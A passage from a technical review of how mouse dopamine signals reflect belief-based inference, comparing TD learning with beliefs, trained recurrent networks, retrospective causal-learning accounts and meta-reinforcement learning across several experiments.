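A learner with beliefs assumes two hidden states, "small block" and "big block", and uses the first reward to judge which one it is in. Babayan and colleagues' model allows for the mouse's imprecise sense of volume by giving each state a bell curve of likely sensations, centred on 1 or 10 microlitres. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 2 microlitres and the two blocks are equally likely beforehand. A first reward of 4 microlitres then leaves a belief of only 0.03 in the big block, and the mouse expects

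0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 ≈ 1.3 microlitres

A second reward of 4 microlitres is then larger than expected. After a first reward of 6 microlitres, the belief in the big block is 0.75 and the expected reward is 7.8, so a second reward of 6 is smaller than expected. For simplicity, the table leaves out any learning of values on the first trial.

| Reward in the block (microlitres) | Belief in "big block" after trial 1 | Error on trial 2, with beliefs | Error on trial 2, with one value |
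|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0 | +4.5 |

With beliefs, the error rises, falls and rises again as the reward gets bigger. Babayan and colleagues looked for this shape in the combined activity of many dopamine neurons, which they measured through an optical fibre as light from a calcium-sensitive protein. On the first trial of a block, the response simply increased with the size of the reward. On the second trial it no longer did, and only the models with beliefs reproduced its shape. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order for the middle sizes, with weaker responses to 2 and 4 microlitres than to 6 and 8. That would contradict its own model fits, and Starkweather and Uchida also describe a response that seemed to subtract either the small or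 the big reward from the one received.)

The first-trial result shows that the neurons could distinguish the new amounts, so the mice had not merely come to taste 4 microlitres as 1. The shape varied between mice. In one it was strong on the second trial and then faded, while in another it lasted until the end of the block.

The mice's licking suggests that they learned from these errors. Thirsty mice lick in anticipation of water, and they lick faster when they expect more. Between the second and third trials, licking increased in blocks with the smaller new rewards, decreased in blocks with the larger ones, and did not change in blocks with the two familiar sizes. Across all trials, a stronger dopamine response to a reward tended to precede an increase in licking on the next trial. This correlation does not show that dopamine caused the change in licking, because the experimenters did not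 manipulate dopamine.

In a stricter test, Babayan and colleagues fitted each model to the dopamine responses to reward, then checked how well its values tracked the licking, which they had not used in the fitting. Both kinds of model did fairly well, but the one with beliefs did better (p = 0.03). Neither was significantly better for the dopamine response to the odour.

Unlike the mice waiting for water, these animals could not have relied on a clock, since the timing was the same in every block. They needed some memory of the last reward, and their expectations had to depend on that memory nonlinearly, changing steeply somewhere between 4 and 6 microlitres. A graded belief would produce this pattern, but so would an all-or-nothing guess. If a mouse took a 6-microlitre block for a big one three times out of four and for a small one otherwise, without doubt on any single trial, its average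 dopamine response would be the same as with a belief of 0.75 that the block was big.

### From dopamine back to the belief

A prediction error is a single number, so quite different beliefs can produce the same error, and the problem with guesses is one example of this. A mouse that expects 5.5 microlitres on average may think 1 and 10 are equally likely, or it may be sure of getting 5.5. Dopamine recordings can rule out some accounts of how an animal arrives at its expectations, such as the account that it learns a single value for the odour in Babayan's task, but they can't reveal the whole belief.

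They are also informative only if dopamine carries prediction errors. A rival theory of causal learning denies that it does, while Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend the idea in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Some inferences may also not affect dopamine. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) gave rats a task with hidden states and found that the animals changed how fast they learned, roughly as Bayesian inference about a change of state would require. Dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a major target of dopamine neurons, did not differ with the learning rate. But in mice choosing between two options, release in the same area did fit Bayesian beliefs, according to *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*.

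The silencing experiment shows that the medial prefrontal cortex contributes to the dopamine pattern in the 90% task, but not that neurons there represent the belief. The region could affect dopamine neurons through direct connections, or indirectly through the striatum or the thalamus. Silencing any necessary link in such a pathway can abolish the pattern, even if the belief is represented elsewhere. Starkweather and colleagues conjecture that the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex supplies the set of possible states and the medial prefrontal cortex assigns probabilities to them. The hippocampus may be involved too, since *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports this dependence in rats.

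How an animal arrives at the right set of states is even less clear. In both mouse studies, the researchers gave the models two states because they had designed the tasks that way. Babayan and colleagues also tried adding a third state for the unfamiliar rewards, but the two-state model still explained the dopamine responses better. A mouse has to learn for itself that there are two kinds of block, or that a reward doesn't always follow an odour. It presumably learns this during the weeks of training, before the recordings that the models explain.

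Starkweather and colleagues proposed a more direct test of their idea. Other studies had linked the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic cortex, to seeking rewards, and the lower part, the infralimbic cortex, to giving up on them. If the upper part represents the belief that a reward is coming and the lower part the belief that none is, then as the mouse waits in the 90% task, activity should decline in the upper part and build up in the lower part. Silencing the upper part should increase the dopamine response to water, and silencing the lower part should reduce it.

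Even if both predictions held, the neurons might not be carrying out Bayes' rule. Hennig and colleagues built a recurrent network that reproduces the dopamine patterns from both mouse studies without being given any beliefs. They call the evidence that animals use beliefs "suggestive, although indirect".

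## A recurrent network trained only to predict reward

The models that explain the mouse experiments start with beliefs computed from a correct description of the task. Hennig and colleagues doubted that animals compute beliefs this way, because an animal would also need that description, and there are documented cases of animals failing to learn or use the right model. Hennig and colleagues also objected that the belief is too large and includes irrelevant states.

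They therefore stopped supplying the beliefs and trained a network only to predict reward, with only odours and rewards as input, to see whether it would still develop something like those beliefs.

### The Value RNN

The belief model feeds its probabilities into a weighted sum, and TD learning adjusts only the weights. Hennig and colleagues' network, the "Value RNN", learns the features as well:

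zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

V̂ₜ = w · zₜ + w₀

Here z is the activity of the network's units, and o is the current observation, which consists of one number for the odour and one for the reward. The function f depends on the strengths of the connections into and between the units. TD learning changes every one of these strengths, as well as the value weights w and the constant w₀. For any such parameter θ,

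change in θ = η × δₜ × (∂V̂ₜ ÷ ∂θ)

where η is the learning rate and δ is the reward prediction error. The last term measures how much the value estimate would change if θ changed slightly, so a positive error moves each parameter in the direction that raises the estimate. For a value weight, this term is simply the activity of its unit. For a connection inside the network it is harder to calculate, because the connection also shaped the earlier activity that led to the present activity. Backpropagation through time does the calculation by tracing these effects back one step at a time.

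Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks on the 100% task from the mouse experiments and 12 on the 90% task. Each network had 50 gated recurrent units, a standard type of unit with adjustable gates that control how much of its previous activity it keeps. Each time step represented 200 milliseconds. The researchers trained the networks for up to 150 passes through 10,000 trials and tested them on new trials.

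After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to the belief model's, so they also matched the dopamine recordings from both tasks. The networks never received the belief model's values as a training target. Another 12 networks, trained only on blocks of small and big rewards, reproduced the unusual response to intermediate sizes.

### Three tests of belief-like activity

Networks can arrive at the same prediction errors in different ways, so Hennig and colleagues examined the network's activity. In their version of the 90% task, the full belief is a list of 25 probabilities, 14 for the time steps after an odour and 11 for the steps between trials. They fitted weighted sums of the network's activity to these probabilities, then measured how much of the beliefs' variance the sums explained on new data (R², where 1 is a perfect match). After training, R² averaged 0.61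 in the 100% task and 0.67 in the 90% task.

Training did not require this result, because the networks were trained to estimate a single number, the value, while the belief consists of 25 numbers. But the same networks had already scored 0.38 and 0.41 before training, and training closed less than half of the gap to a perfect score.

For the second test, Hennig and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate the hidden state from the network's activity, and scored it by the probability it gave to the true state. No decoder can be expected to beat the belief itself, which uses the observations as well as possible. The trained networks came close to this limit and did much better than untrained ones.

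The third test concerns how activity changes when there is no new input. A mouse that believes it is between trials should keep that belief until the next odour, so the belief is a fixed point, a state that stays the same without new input. After an odour in the 90% task, the belief should return to this fixed point in about 15 steps, once water can no longer arrive. After a reward, it should return in 10 steps, the shortest gap before another odour. Hennig and colleagues called these durations the odour memory and the reward memory.

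The odour memory was longer than the reward memory in every trained network. It was also longer in every network trained on the 100% task than in any trained on the 90% task. This second result makes sense because the water always came in the 100% task, so nothing in training determined what the network should do if it didn't.

The match was looser for the networks trained on blocks. A belief that the current block is a big one should last through any pause. The networks' activity settled in a different place for each kind of block, but stayed there only for as long as the longest pause in training, 65 steps or 13 seconds. It then drifted to a single resting point, which was the one for small blocks in the example that Hennig and colleagues show. This could be tested in animals with an unusually long pause in a big block. A mouse that worked like the example network would then expect a small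 reward, whereas a mouse with a proper belief would still expect a big one.

### Small networks and random ones

Networks with only two units also learned the value, and their prediction errors matched the belief model's. But their activity reproduced the 25 probabilities much less accurately and was less informative about the true state. Hennig and colleagues concluded that a network does not need belief-like activity to predict value.

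This is correct if "belief-like" means that weighted sums of the activity give the probabilities. But two units can supply only two independent patterns of variation, so weighted sums of their activity could not have reproduced 25 probabilities, whatever the networks had learned. In the 90% task, the belief depends only on what the last event was and how long ago it happened. Two units could in principle encode both, and a more flexible readout could then recover the entire belief. The results from the small networks show that accurate prediction does not require a unit, or a simple combination of units, for each probability, but not that the networks had lost the information.

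Neither mouse task could show that, because every hidden state affects the timing or size of the reward. A better test would include a hidden state that doesn't affect reward, such as which of two identical bottles the odour came from. A full belief would include the bottle's identity, while a network trained only to predict reward could leave it out.

Hennig and colleagues tested networks with fixed random connections, training only the value weights. With a suitable overall connection strength, these networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones. Their activity could also be transformed into beliefs or used to decode the hidden state. An odour or a reward triggers a long, varied response in such a network, from which a trained readout can extract almost any pattern. Decoding a belief from recorded neurons therefore does not show that those neurons have learned anything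 about the task.

The two kinds of network differed only in how long their memories lasted. In the best random networks, activity took around 200 steps to settle after either an odour or a reward. Hennig and colleagues suggest looking for the same difference in the cortex. If the cortex works like a trained network, its response to an odour should outlast its response to a reward, and the odour response should last longer in mice trained on the 100% task.

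Such a result would be evidence that the cortex had adapted to the task, but not that it represented beliefs. In the 90% task, value also stops changing about 15 steps after an odour and 10 steps after a reward, so a signal that encoded only value would settle at the same times. The two-unit networks also passed this test.

The silencing experiment in mice is a further problem for the network as a model of the brain. Silencing seemed to disrupt inference about missing rewards but not timing, and Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that a single-layer network cannot distinguish between these two sources of uncertainty.

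### Whether a brain could learn this way

Brains probably do not use backpropagation through time. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to their doing so. If the recurrent network is in the cortex and the value weights are the connections from the cortex to the striatum, the rule for changing a cortical connection requires the strengths of connections elsewhere, which the cortex cannot access. The method also adds up errors backwards in time, so it can change the connections only after a stretch of experience is over.

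Murray (2019), in *Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback*, had already trained recurrent networks without these requirements, in tasks where the network's output error was known. Tsurumi and colleagues extended the idea to TD learning, in which the true value is unknown and the error is a single number. They replaced the value weights in the learning rule with a fixed set of random numbers, c, and considered only the influence of the previous time step.

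The rule works because the value weights come to resemble the random numbers, c. After a positive error, the recurrent connections change so that the activity moves towards c. The value weights grow in proportion to activity, so they also move towards c, which becomes a usable substitute for them. In simulations with seven units, the angle between the two sets of numbers shrank over the trials, and networks with better alignment tended to learn higher values just before the reward, as they should. Requiring both sets to be zero or positive, like the strengths of excitatory connections, did not harm learning and may even have improved it, because two lists of positive numbers are roughly aligned from the start.

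In the simple simulated task, a reward came three steps (1.5 seconds) after a cue, and the gap before the next cue varied. After 1,000 trials, networks with random feedback had learned the values about as accurately as networks that used the real value weights, and more accurately than networks with fixed random connections. The learning rules for both trained versions went back only one step, so this was not a comparison with full backpropagation through time. Errors grew when Tsurumi and colleagues lengthened the delay to as many as six steps. The 90% task is considerably harder, because its delays last up to 14 steps, though each step is shorter, and the reward sometimes doesn't come.

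### A rival account of dopamine

Whatever the learning rule, a Value RNN in the brain would need a signal that carries the reward prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, deny that dopamine is that signal. In their theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back and asks what came before it. If a cue precedes rewards more often than chance would predict, the animal treats it as a possible cause. Bayes' rule then converts this backward-looking association into a forecast:

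P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × number of rewards ÷ number of cues

If every reward follows a cue but there are twice as many cues as rewards, the forecast is 1 × ½, or 50%. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. The signal is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

The two theories mostly make the same predictions about the classic dopamine findings. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to sugar grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. A prediction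 error should instead have started high and then fallen slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising.

In another test, a cue predicted sugar after three seconds, and a second cue sometimes arrived during the wait. An ordinary TD model restarts its timing at the second cue, as if the first reward had failed to come, and so predicts a dip in dopamine. Jeong and colleagues instead found a rise, though smaller than usual. In a task with two successive cues before the reward, they also suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Under TD learning, this should have kept the first cue from gaining value, but all the mice learned the task and the first cue still came to evoke a dopamine response.

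Some of these results count against particular assumptions about states more than against TD learning itself. A TD model with a state for "two rewards on the way" would predict a rise at the second cue, although it gives no obvious reason for the rise to be smaller. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every possible set of states, but they object that this freedom to choose states makes TD theories of dopamine impossible to refute at present. The objection is fair for any model whose states a researcher chooses after seeing the data.

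### Extra water, with and without a warning

One of the eleven tests kept the reward after the cue but added unpredictable rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the cue fell, and it fell faster than when the cue stopped leading to reward. The retrospective theory predicts this because the cue no longer precedes many of the rewards. A TD model that leaves out the time between trials predicts no change.

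Qian and colleagues added a control group to this kind of experiment. They first trained 30 mice with odour A, which led to water 75% of the time, and odour B, which never did. Odour A came on 40% of trials and odour B on 20%. The rest were blank. After five sessions, six mice continued as before. For 11 others, water now came on 75% of the blank trials, with no odour before it. The remaining mice got the same extra water, but it followed a new odour, C.

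A traditional measure of contingency is the probability of reward with the cue minus the probability without it. For odour A this was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 at first. Extra water raised the probability of reward without odour A to 0.5, reducing the contingency to 0.25, whether or not odour C preceded that water. Half of all rewards followed odour A in both groups, so a retrospective measure does not distinguish them either.

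The mice nevertheless behaved differently. Those with unannounced water licked less after odour A, while those with announced water licked as much as before. In recordings from dopamine axons in 13 of the mice, the response to odour A fell sharply in the eight with unannounced water and much less in the five with announced water. The smaller fall was still statistically significant, so the abstract's description of the response as unchanged is slightly too strong.

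Qian and colleagues then simulated the experiment with several models:

| Model | Response to odour A with unannounced water | Response to odour A with announced water |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |
| TD, with states only between odour and water | No change | No change |
| TD, with a perfect clock between trials | Fell | Fell about as much |
| TD, with one state for the general setting | Fell | Fell less, but only with implausibly steep discounting |
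| TD, with beliefs about the time between trials | Fell | Fell less |
| Value RNN | Fell | Fell less |
| Retrospective model | Fell | Fell about as much |

The successful belief model divides the time between trials into two hidden states, "wait" and "pre". The mouse starts in "wait" after a trial ends, and its belief that it has moved to "pre" grows over time. TD learning predicts that the response to odour A depends on how much the odour raises the value from its level just before. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment in the "pre" state, which makes this state valuable, so the odour raises the value less. Announced water is always at least 3.5 seconds away, and the model values a reward that far off at only about a quarter of an immediate one.

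The licking also fitted this model. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after odour B and gradually started again as the next trial approached. Under this model, the dopamine response to odour A should also be weaker on trials when the mouse was already licking more. Qian and colleagues report this relationship for the group, but the evidence across the eight mice was borderline (p = 0.057).

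They tried 21,000 parameter combinations for the retrospective model, including those its supporters had published, and none reproduced the pattern. The model begins by comparing events with their average rates, which are nearly the same in the two groups, so adjusting the parameters cannot help much. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* proposes another measure of contingency, which compares the rate of reward during a cue with the rate over the whole session. On its own, that comparison would also give the same result for both groups.

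The Value RNN partly answers the complaint about freely chosen states. Qian and colleagues designed the "wait" and "pre" states to suit their task, but the network received only the odours and the water. In networks that reproduced the fall in response to odour A, a linear readout of the activity could also recover the belief in the "wait" state, with an R² of at least 0.57. This support is not entirely independent, because Hennig, Gershman and Uchida co-wrote both Value RNN papers.

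The network also does not explain how the mice learned. It made 300 passes through 10,000 simulated trials of the first stage alone, whereas the mice had at most 800 trials in that stage. Qian and colleagues call this training method biologically implausible. Their experiment is strong evidence against the retrospective model in its published form, but it addresses only one of the eleven kinds of test that Jeong and colleagues used. The growing response to random drops of sugar, for example, still needs an explanation.

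### Learning speed and errors about neutral cues

The simulations by Qian and colleagues compare models after learning has finished, so they don't address how fast animals learn. The laboratory behind the retrospective theory has since studied that question. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to associate a short tone with sugar and varied only the gap between trials. Mice with 60-second gaps needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in response to the tone, while mice with 600-second gaps needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared before the licking did, after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second, again a roughly tenfold difference.

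Two more groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, needed 176 and 16.7 trials. Multiplying the trials by the gap gives about an hour and a half in all four groups. Mice could therefore receive a tenth as many trials in the same total time without learning more slowly. In a standard TD model, the researcher sets the learning rate, and nothing in the theory ties it to the time between rewards. A modeller could add a rule linking the two, but Burke and colleagues' retrospective model already implies one, because learning happens when a reward arrives and depends on how rare rewards are.

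These findings are compatible with those of Qian and colleagues. The brain could learn at a rate set by the spacing of rewards and still end up with values that depend on beliefs about the time between trials. No model in either paper has been shown to account for both sets of findings.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) challenges another assumption, that dopamine's prediction error concerns only reward. Costa and colleagues presented rats with pairs of cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any reward. Dopamine responses in the nucleus accumbens shrank for all four cues as they became familiar, but shrank more for B and D, which the rats could predict. When Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the cues in another group, the responses to B and D returned immediately. Familiarity cannot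 explain this, because the reversal did not change how often the rats had encountered each cue.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that dopamine mostly follows a simple TD model in tasks that the model can solve, and departs from it in tasks that demand more. The rats' responses to neutral cues are one such departure. If dopamine also reports errors about what an animal will sense next, it could train a network to predict observations as well as rewards, as researchers do with some artificial agents. This training would encourage the network to learn about hidden states that the Value RNN did not need to predict reward.

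## Choosing when the better option switches unseen: inference and reward learning in mice

In the conditioning experiments, the mice got water whatever they did. When an animal has to choose, a reward can influence its next choice by strengthening the action that led to it, as in TD learning. But a reward can also be evidence about a hidden state, in which case it may change what the animal expects from actions it did not take. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) gives the example of weekends. People don't relearn every Saturday morning what going to work is worth. They know it is a different kind of day, even though the world looks the same when they wake up.

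### Reward as reinforcement and as evidence

Suppose a mouse can look for water on the left or the right. The good side pays 80% of the time and the bad side 20%. After each trial there is a 5% chance that the sides swap without notice. The hidden state is which side is good, and the mouse starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is the left. It goes left and finds water. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

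0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The sides may swap before the next trial, which brings the belief down to

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

The mouse goes left again and finds nothing. The belief falls to

0.77 × 0.2 ÷ (0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.8) ≈ 0.46

The failure slightly outweighs the earlier success because the success is older, and the sides may have swapped since.

A simple value learner keeps a separate value for each side and updates only the value of the side it chose. The table compares the two methods when the simple learner starts with both values at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3.

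| After the mouse finds | Left, with beliefs | Left, simple learner | Right, with beliefs | Right, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the left | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Then nothing on the left | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Both methods favour the left after the first trial and narrowly favour the right after the second, so the mouse's choices would hardly distinguish them. But they assign different values to the right side after the first trial. If the mouse went there next and found water, the prediction error would be 0.66 with beliefs and 0.50 without. Dopamine recordings might therefore distinguish the methods better than choices would.

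### A choice with two steps

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used a task that separates the action from the place where the reward appears. A mouse poked its nose into a left or a right port, which lit up either an upper or a lower port where it might get water. For some mice, choosing left lit up the upper port 80% of the time and the lower port 20% of the time, while choosing right did the reverse. For the other mice, these odds were swapped. Each mouse's odds of reaching the upper or lower port never changed, but the odds of water changed from one block of trials to the next without any signal. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80% of the time and the lower port 20%, in others it was the reverse, and in the rest both gave water 50% of the time.

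Suppose that going left usually leads to the upper port, but a mouse goes left, ends up at the lower port, and gets water there. The water is evidence that the lower port is the good one, and going right is the better way to reach it, whereas simple reinforcement would make the mouse go left again. If the mouse's belief that the lower port is good started at 0.5, it rises to 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.61 for going right and 0.39 for going left (ignoring the chance of a new block).

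Over about 181,000 trials, the 18 mice tended to repeat a choice that had led to water by the common route and to switch sides after one that had led to water by the rare route, so they were not simply repeating rewarded actions. When they got no water, however, the route made little difference to their next choice. This is odd, because an empty upper port indicates that the lower port is better just as reliably as water at the lower port does.

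An ordinary Bayesian model could not reproduce this pattern, so the researchers changed the model to distinguish rewards by port but treat all failures as the same event. In this model, a failure has a probability of 0.5 whichever port is good, so it gives no information about which port that is. The changed model matched the mice's choices well, which suggests that they ignored about half of the available evidence.

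A planner without beliefs also matched the mice's choices, so the choices alone were not enough to tell which account was right. The planner learned a separate value for each water port, with different learning rates for success and failure, and used the known routes to decide between left and right. The two models differ in whether water at one port changes the estimate of the other. The planner's estimate of the lower port stays the same after water at the upper one, whereas a mouse that infers a single hidden state would lower it.

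The dopamine recordings favoured inference. The researchers measured calcium in dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and both calcium in their axons and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum. After water at one port, the dopamine response was weaker if the next trial led to the other port. In the nucleus accumbens, this effect reversed when the outcome arrived, as expected for a prediction error, because a mouse that expects less is more surprised by water. The other two regions did not show this reversal when the researchers considered only the effect of the previous outcome.

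These results show that the mice linked the values of the two ports, but not that they computed probabilities. A learner that lowered one port's value whenever it raised the other's would produce the same effect.

### Stimulating and silencing dopamine neurons

If dopamine's response to water changes the next choice, adding or removing dopamine at that moment should change it too. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested this in a new group of mice whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light. On a quarter of trials, they delivered a short burst of light either just after the left-or-right choice or when a sound signaled whether water was coming.

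Stimulation just after the choice made the mice slightly but significantly more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice, although natural dopamine responses were largest at that point. But it made the mice start the next trial sooner, so it was strong enough to affect their behavior.

Stimulation at the outcome had no statistically significant effect on the tendency to repeat a choice, but the estimated effect was positive and a little under half the size of the effect of stimulation after the choice, so a small effect remains possible. There is stronger evidence that stimulation did not act like water, which had opposite effects on the next choice after common and rare routes. The data were about 21 times more probable if stimulation had no such effect than if it had one between zero and the full effect of water.

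In another group, the researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for a second at a time. This also left the next choice unchanged. For silencing at the outcome, the data were about 16 times more probable if it had no effect than if it weakened water's influence. The same light did discourage mice from repeating an action in a simpler task, so it could affect learning.

### Predicting in the cortex, valuing in the basal ganglia

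Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model to explain how dopamine could look like a prediction error yet have so little influence on the next choice. A recurrent network of 16 units represents the frontal cortex and learns to predict the next observation from earlier observations and actions. A feedforward network represents the basal ganglia. It receives the current observation and the recurrent network's activity, and learns values and actions from reward prediction errors.

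To predict whether water would come, the cortical network had to carry information from earlier outcomes forward in its activity. As a result, its activity tracked which port was better, although the network was never given a label for this. The tracking continued even at the moment of choice, when the next observation did not depend on which port was better. The Value RNN, by contrast, developed its memory only from errors in predicting reward.

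After training, the researchers held all the network's connections fixed. The network still adapted when a new block began, because each outcome changed the cortical activity and the basal ganglia had already learned what to do for each pattern. Water at one port raised that port's value and lowered the other's, as in the mice. The network neglected failures as the mice did only when the researchers blanked out the cortical input whenever there was no reward, which shows how the neglect could arise but not why a brain would work that way.

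The network also explains why the timing of stimulation matters. The researchers simulated a burst of dopamine as a positive prediction error that changed the connections in the basal ganglia. A burst after the mouse goes left strengthens its tendency to go left at the next choice. A burst after it pokes the upper port strengthens its tendency to poke that port when it is lit, which doesn't affect whether it goes left or right. The network accounts less well for the silencing results. By the same logic, silencing dopamine just after the choice should have made the mice less likely to repeat it, but it had no detectable effect.

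### A faster task with two ports

*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes a simpler task without the intermediate step. Five mice chose between a left and a right port. One port gave a reward 75% of the time it was chosen and the other never did. The ports swapped reward probabilities after the mouse earned 7 to 23 rewards, and the mice typically took two or three trials to change sides.

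In this task, water proves that the mouse has found the good port, but a failure is ambiguous. If the ports have a 5% chance of swapping after each trial, which is about right for a mouse that usually chooses well, the belief that the port is good is 0.95 after a reward. One failure reduces it to 0.79 and a second to about 0.49, allowing for a possible swap each time. The mice likewise became less likely to stay after one failure, and even less likely after two. Unlike the mice in the two-step task, they clearly used failures, perhaps because failures were the only sign that the ports had swapped.

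The researchers compared eight models. The table shows each model's fit relative to a simple value learner with separate learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected. The scores for choices use the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better for choices, and higher scores are better for dopamine.

| Model | Fit to choices | Fit to dopamine release |
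|---|---|---|
| Simple value learner | 0 | 0 |
| Also moves the unchosen port's value the opposite way | −362 | −19 |
| Lets the unchosen port's value fade | −646 | +19 |
| Keeps a fading tally of rewarded choices | −653 | not tested |
| Learns faster after recent surprises (Pearce–Hall) | −656 | +20 |
| Adjusts how fast it learns from bad surprises | −678 | +23 |
| Beliefs, with fixed values | −537 | +119 |
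| Beliefs, with learned values | −531 | +81 |

Contrary to the paper's abstract, the mice's choices do not favour the models with beliefs. Four models without beliefs had better average scores than both models with them, though the differences were not statistically significant. The dopamine signal does favour the models with beliefs, by a wide margin. It also counts against the suggestion that the mice merely moved the two values in opposite directions, since the model that did this predicted dopamine no better than the simple learner.

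The belief model fits better partly because of how it handles several rewards in a row. A single reward shows which port is good, so earlier outcomes should no longer matter. With a 5% chance of a swap, a mouse with beliefs then expects 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and another reward always produces an error of about 0.29. The simple learner had a high average learning rate of 0.85 for better-than-expected outcomes. Starting from a value of zero, its error on the next reward would be 0.15 after one reward and 0.02 after two. In the mice, the response to water after a rewarded trial never disappeared, and it was much the same whatever had happened earlier.

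A more direct test would measure how dopamine responds when a mouse gets water at one port, changes sides and gets water again. But the mice rarely left a port that had just given water, so only 94 of the 30,707 trials began such a sequence. The mice had also trained for about ten days before the recordings, so the experiment cannot show how they learned to infer the swaps.

### When dopamine changes the next choice

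The bandit study found that dopamine follows the mouse's beliefs, while Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found that changing dopamine at the outcome does not affect the next choice. These findings can both be true if the reward changes the belief directly, and the belief then determines the next choice and how much reward the mouse expects. Dopamine would signal the prediction error without changing the belief. The model fits in the bandit study are consistent with this explanation. Letting prediction errors adjust the values did not help the model explain the choices, and in a less restricted version of the model, the best-fitting learning rate was zero for most mice.

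Manipulating dopamine might still have different effects in the two tasks. In the bandit task, water follows the left-or-right choice directly, so there is no second poke for dopamine to strengthen. According to the network model, a burst of dopamine at the outcome should strengthen the left-or-right choice instead.

Dopamine can guide choices in other tasks. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, mice turned a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons instead of water. A sound that signalled stimulation followed turns in one direction 70% of the time and turns in the other 10% of the time, and the directions swapped without notice. The mice adjusted their choices to get the stimulation. The stimulation may have reinforced the turns, but the mice may also have treated the sound or the stimulation as evidence about which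 direction was better. In the two-step task, stimulation came at random, so it provided no such evidence.

Training may matter as well, because an animal has to learn that there is a hidden state before it can infer when the state has changed. In *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning*, mice learned over ten days to turn left for food before the researchers reversed the rule. Silencing a different group of dopamine neurons during the turn weakened early reversal learning. These mice had been trained on only one rule, whereas Blanco-Pozo's had spent four to six weeks learning the two-step task.

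### A network that adapts without changing its connections

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, had already proposed that dopamine works slowly in this way. In their theory, dopamine's prediction errors gradually train the connections of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. Over many related problems, the network becomes able to learn from rewards through its activity alone. They call this meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process produces another.

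Such a network was trained on a series of problems with two options, then tested on new problems with its connections fixed. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one. It found the better option sooner when the two reward probabilities had always added up to 1 during training, because a result from one option then also gave information about the other.

Training changed the network's connections with a learning rate of 0.00005, but the trained network adjusted its choices thousands of times faster. It also adjusted them faster when the reward probabilities changed often, as people had in an earlier experiment, although no one had programmed it to do this.

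The network also reproduced a dopamine result from monkeys. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues showed monkeys a target on the left or the right, only one of which led to juice, and occasionally switched which one did. After a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other. The simulated prediction errors changed in the same way, because they depended on a value estimate from the recurrent network, whose activity had come to represent which target was currently rewarded.

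Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose that reward prediction errors train the recurrent network, whereas Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose that errors in predicting observations do. Both networks reproduce the main pattern of choices in the two-step task, so that pattern doesn't distinguish the theories. To tell them apart, an experimenter could disrupt dopamine signals throughout training and record from the frontal cortex. If the cortex learns by predicting observations, its activity should still come to track the better port, even if the mouse never learns to choose well.

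Wang and Kurth-Nelson also tried a version in which dopamine both trains the network and provides it with information about recent rewards. Simulated stimulation then changed the network's choices while its connections stayed fixed, much as real stimulation changed rats' choices between two levers in an experiment by Stopper and colleagues. The results from mice in the two-step task are evidence against this version, at least when a sound has already signaled the outcome.

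Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the division between slow and fast learning in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. In five mice, the researchers used a light-activated protein to block a common form of synaptic strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex after every choice for 30 sessions. These mice were slower than five control mice to learn to follow recent rewards. The same intervention had no detectable effect on mice that had already mastered the task.

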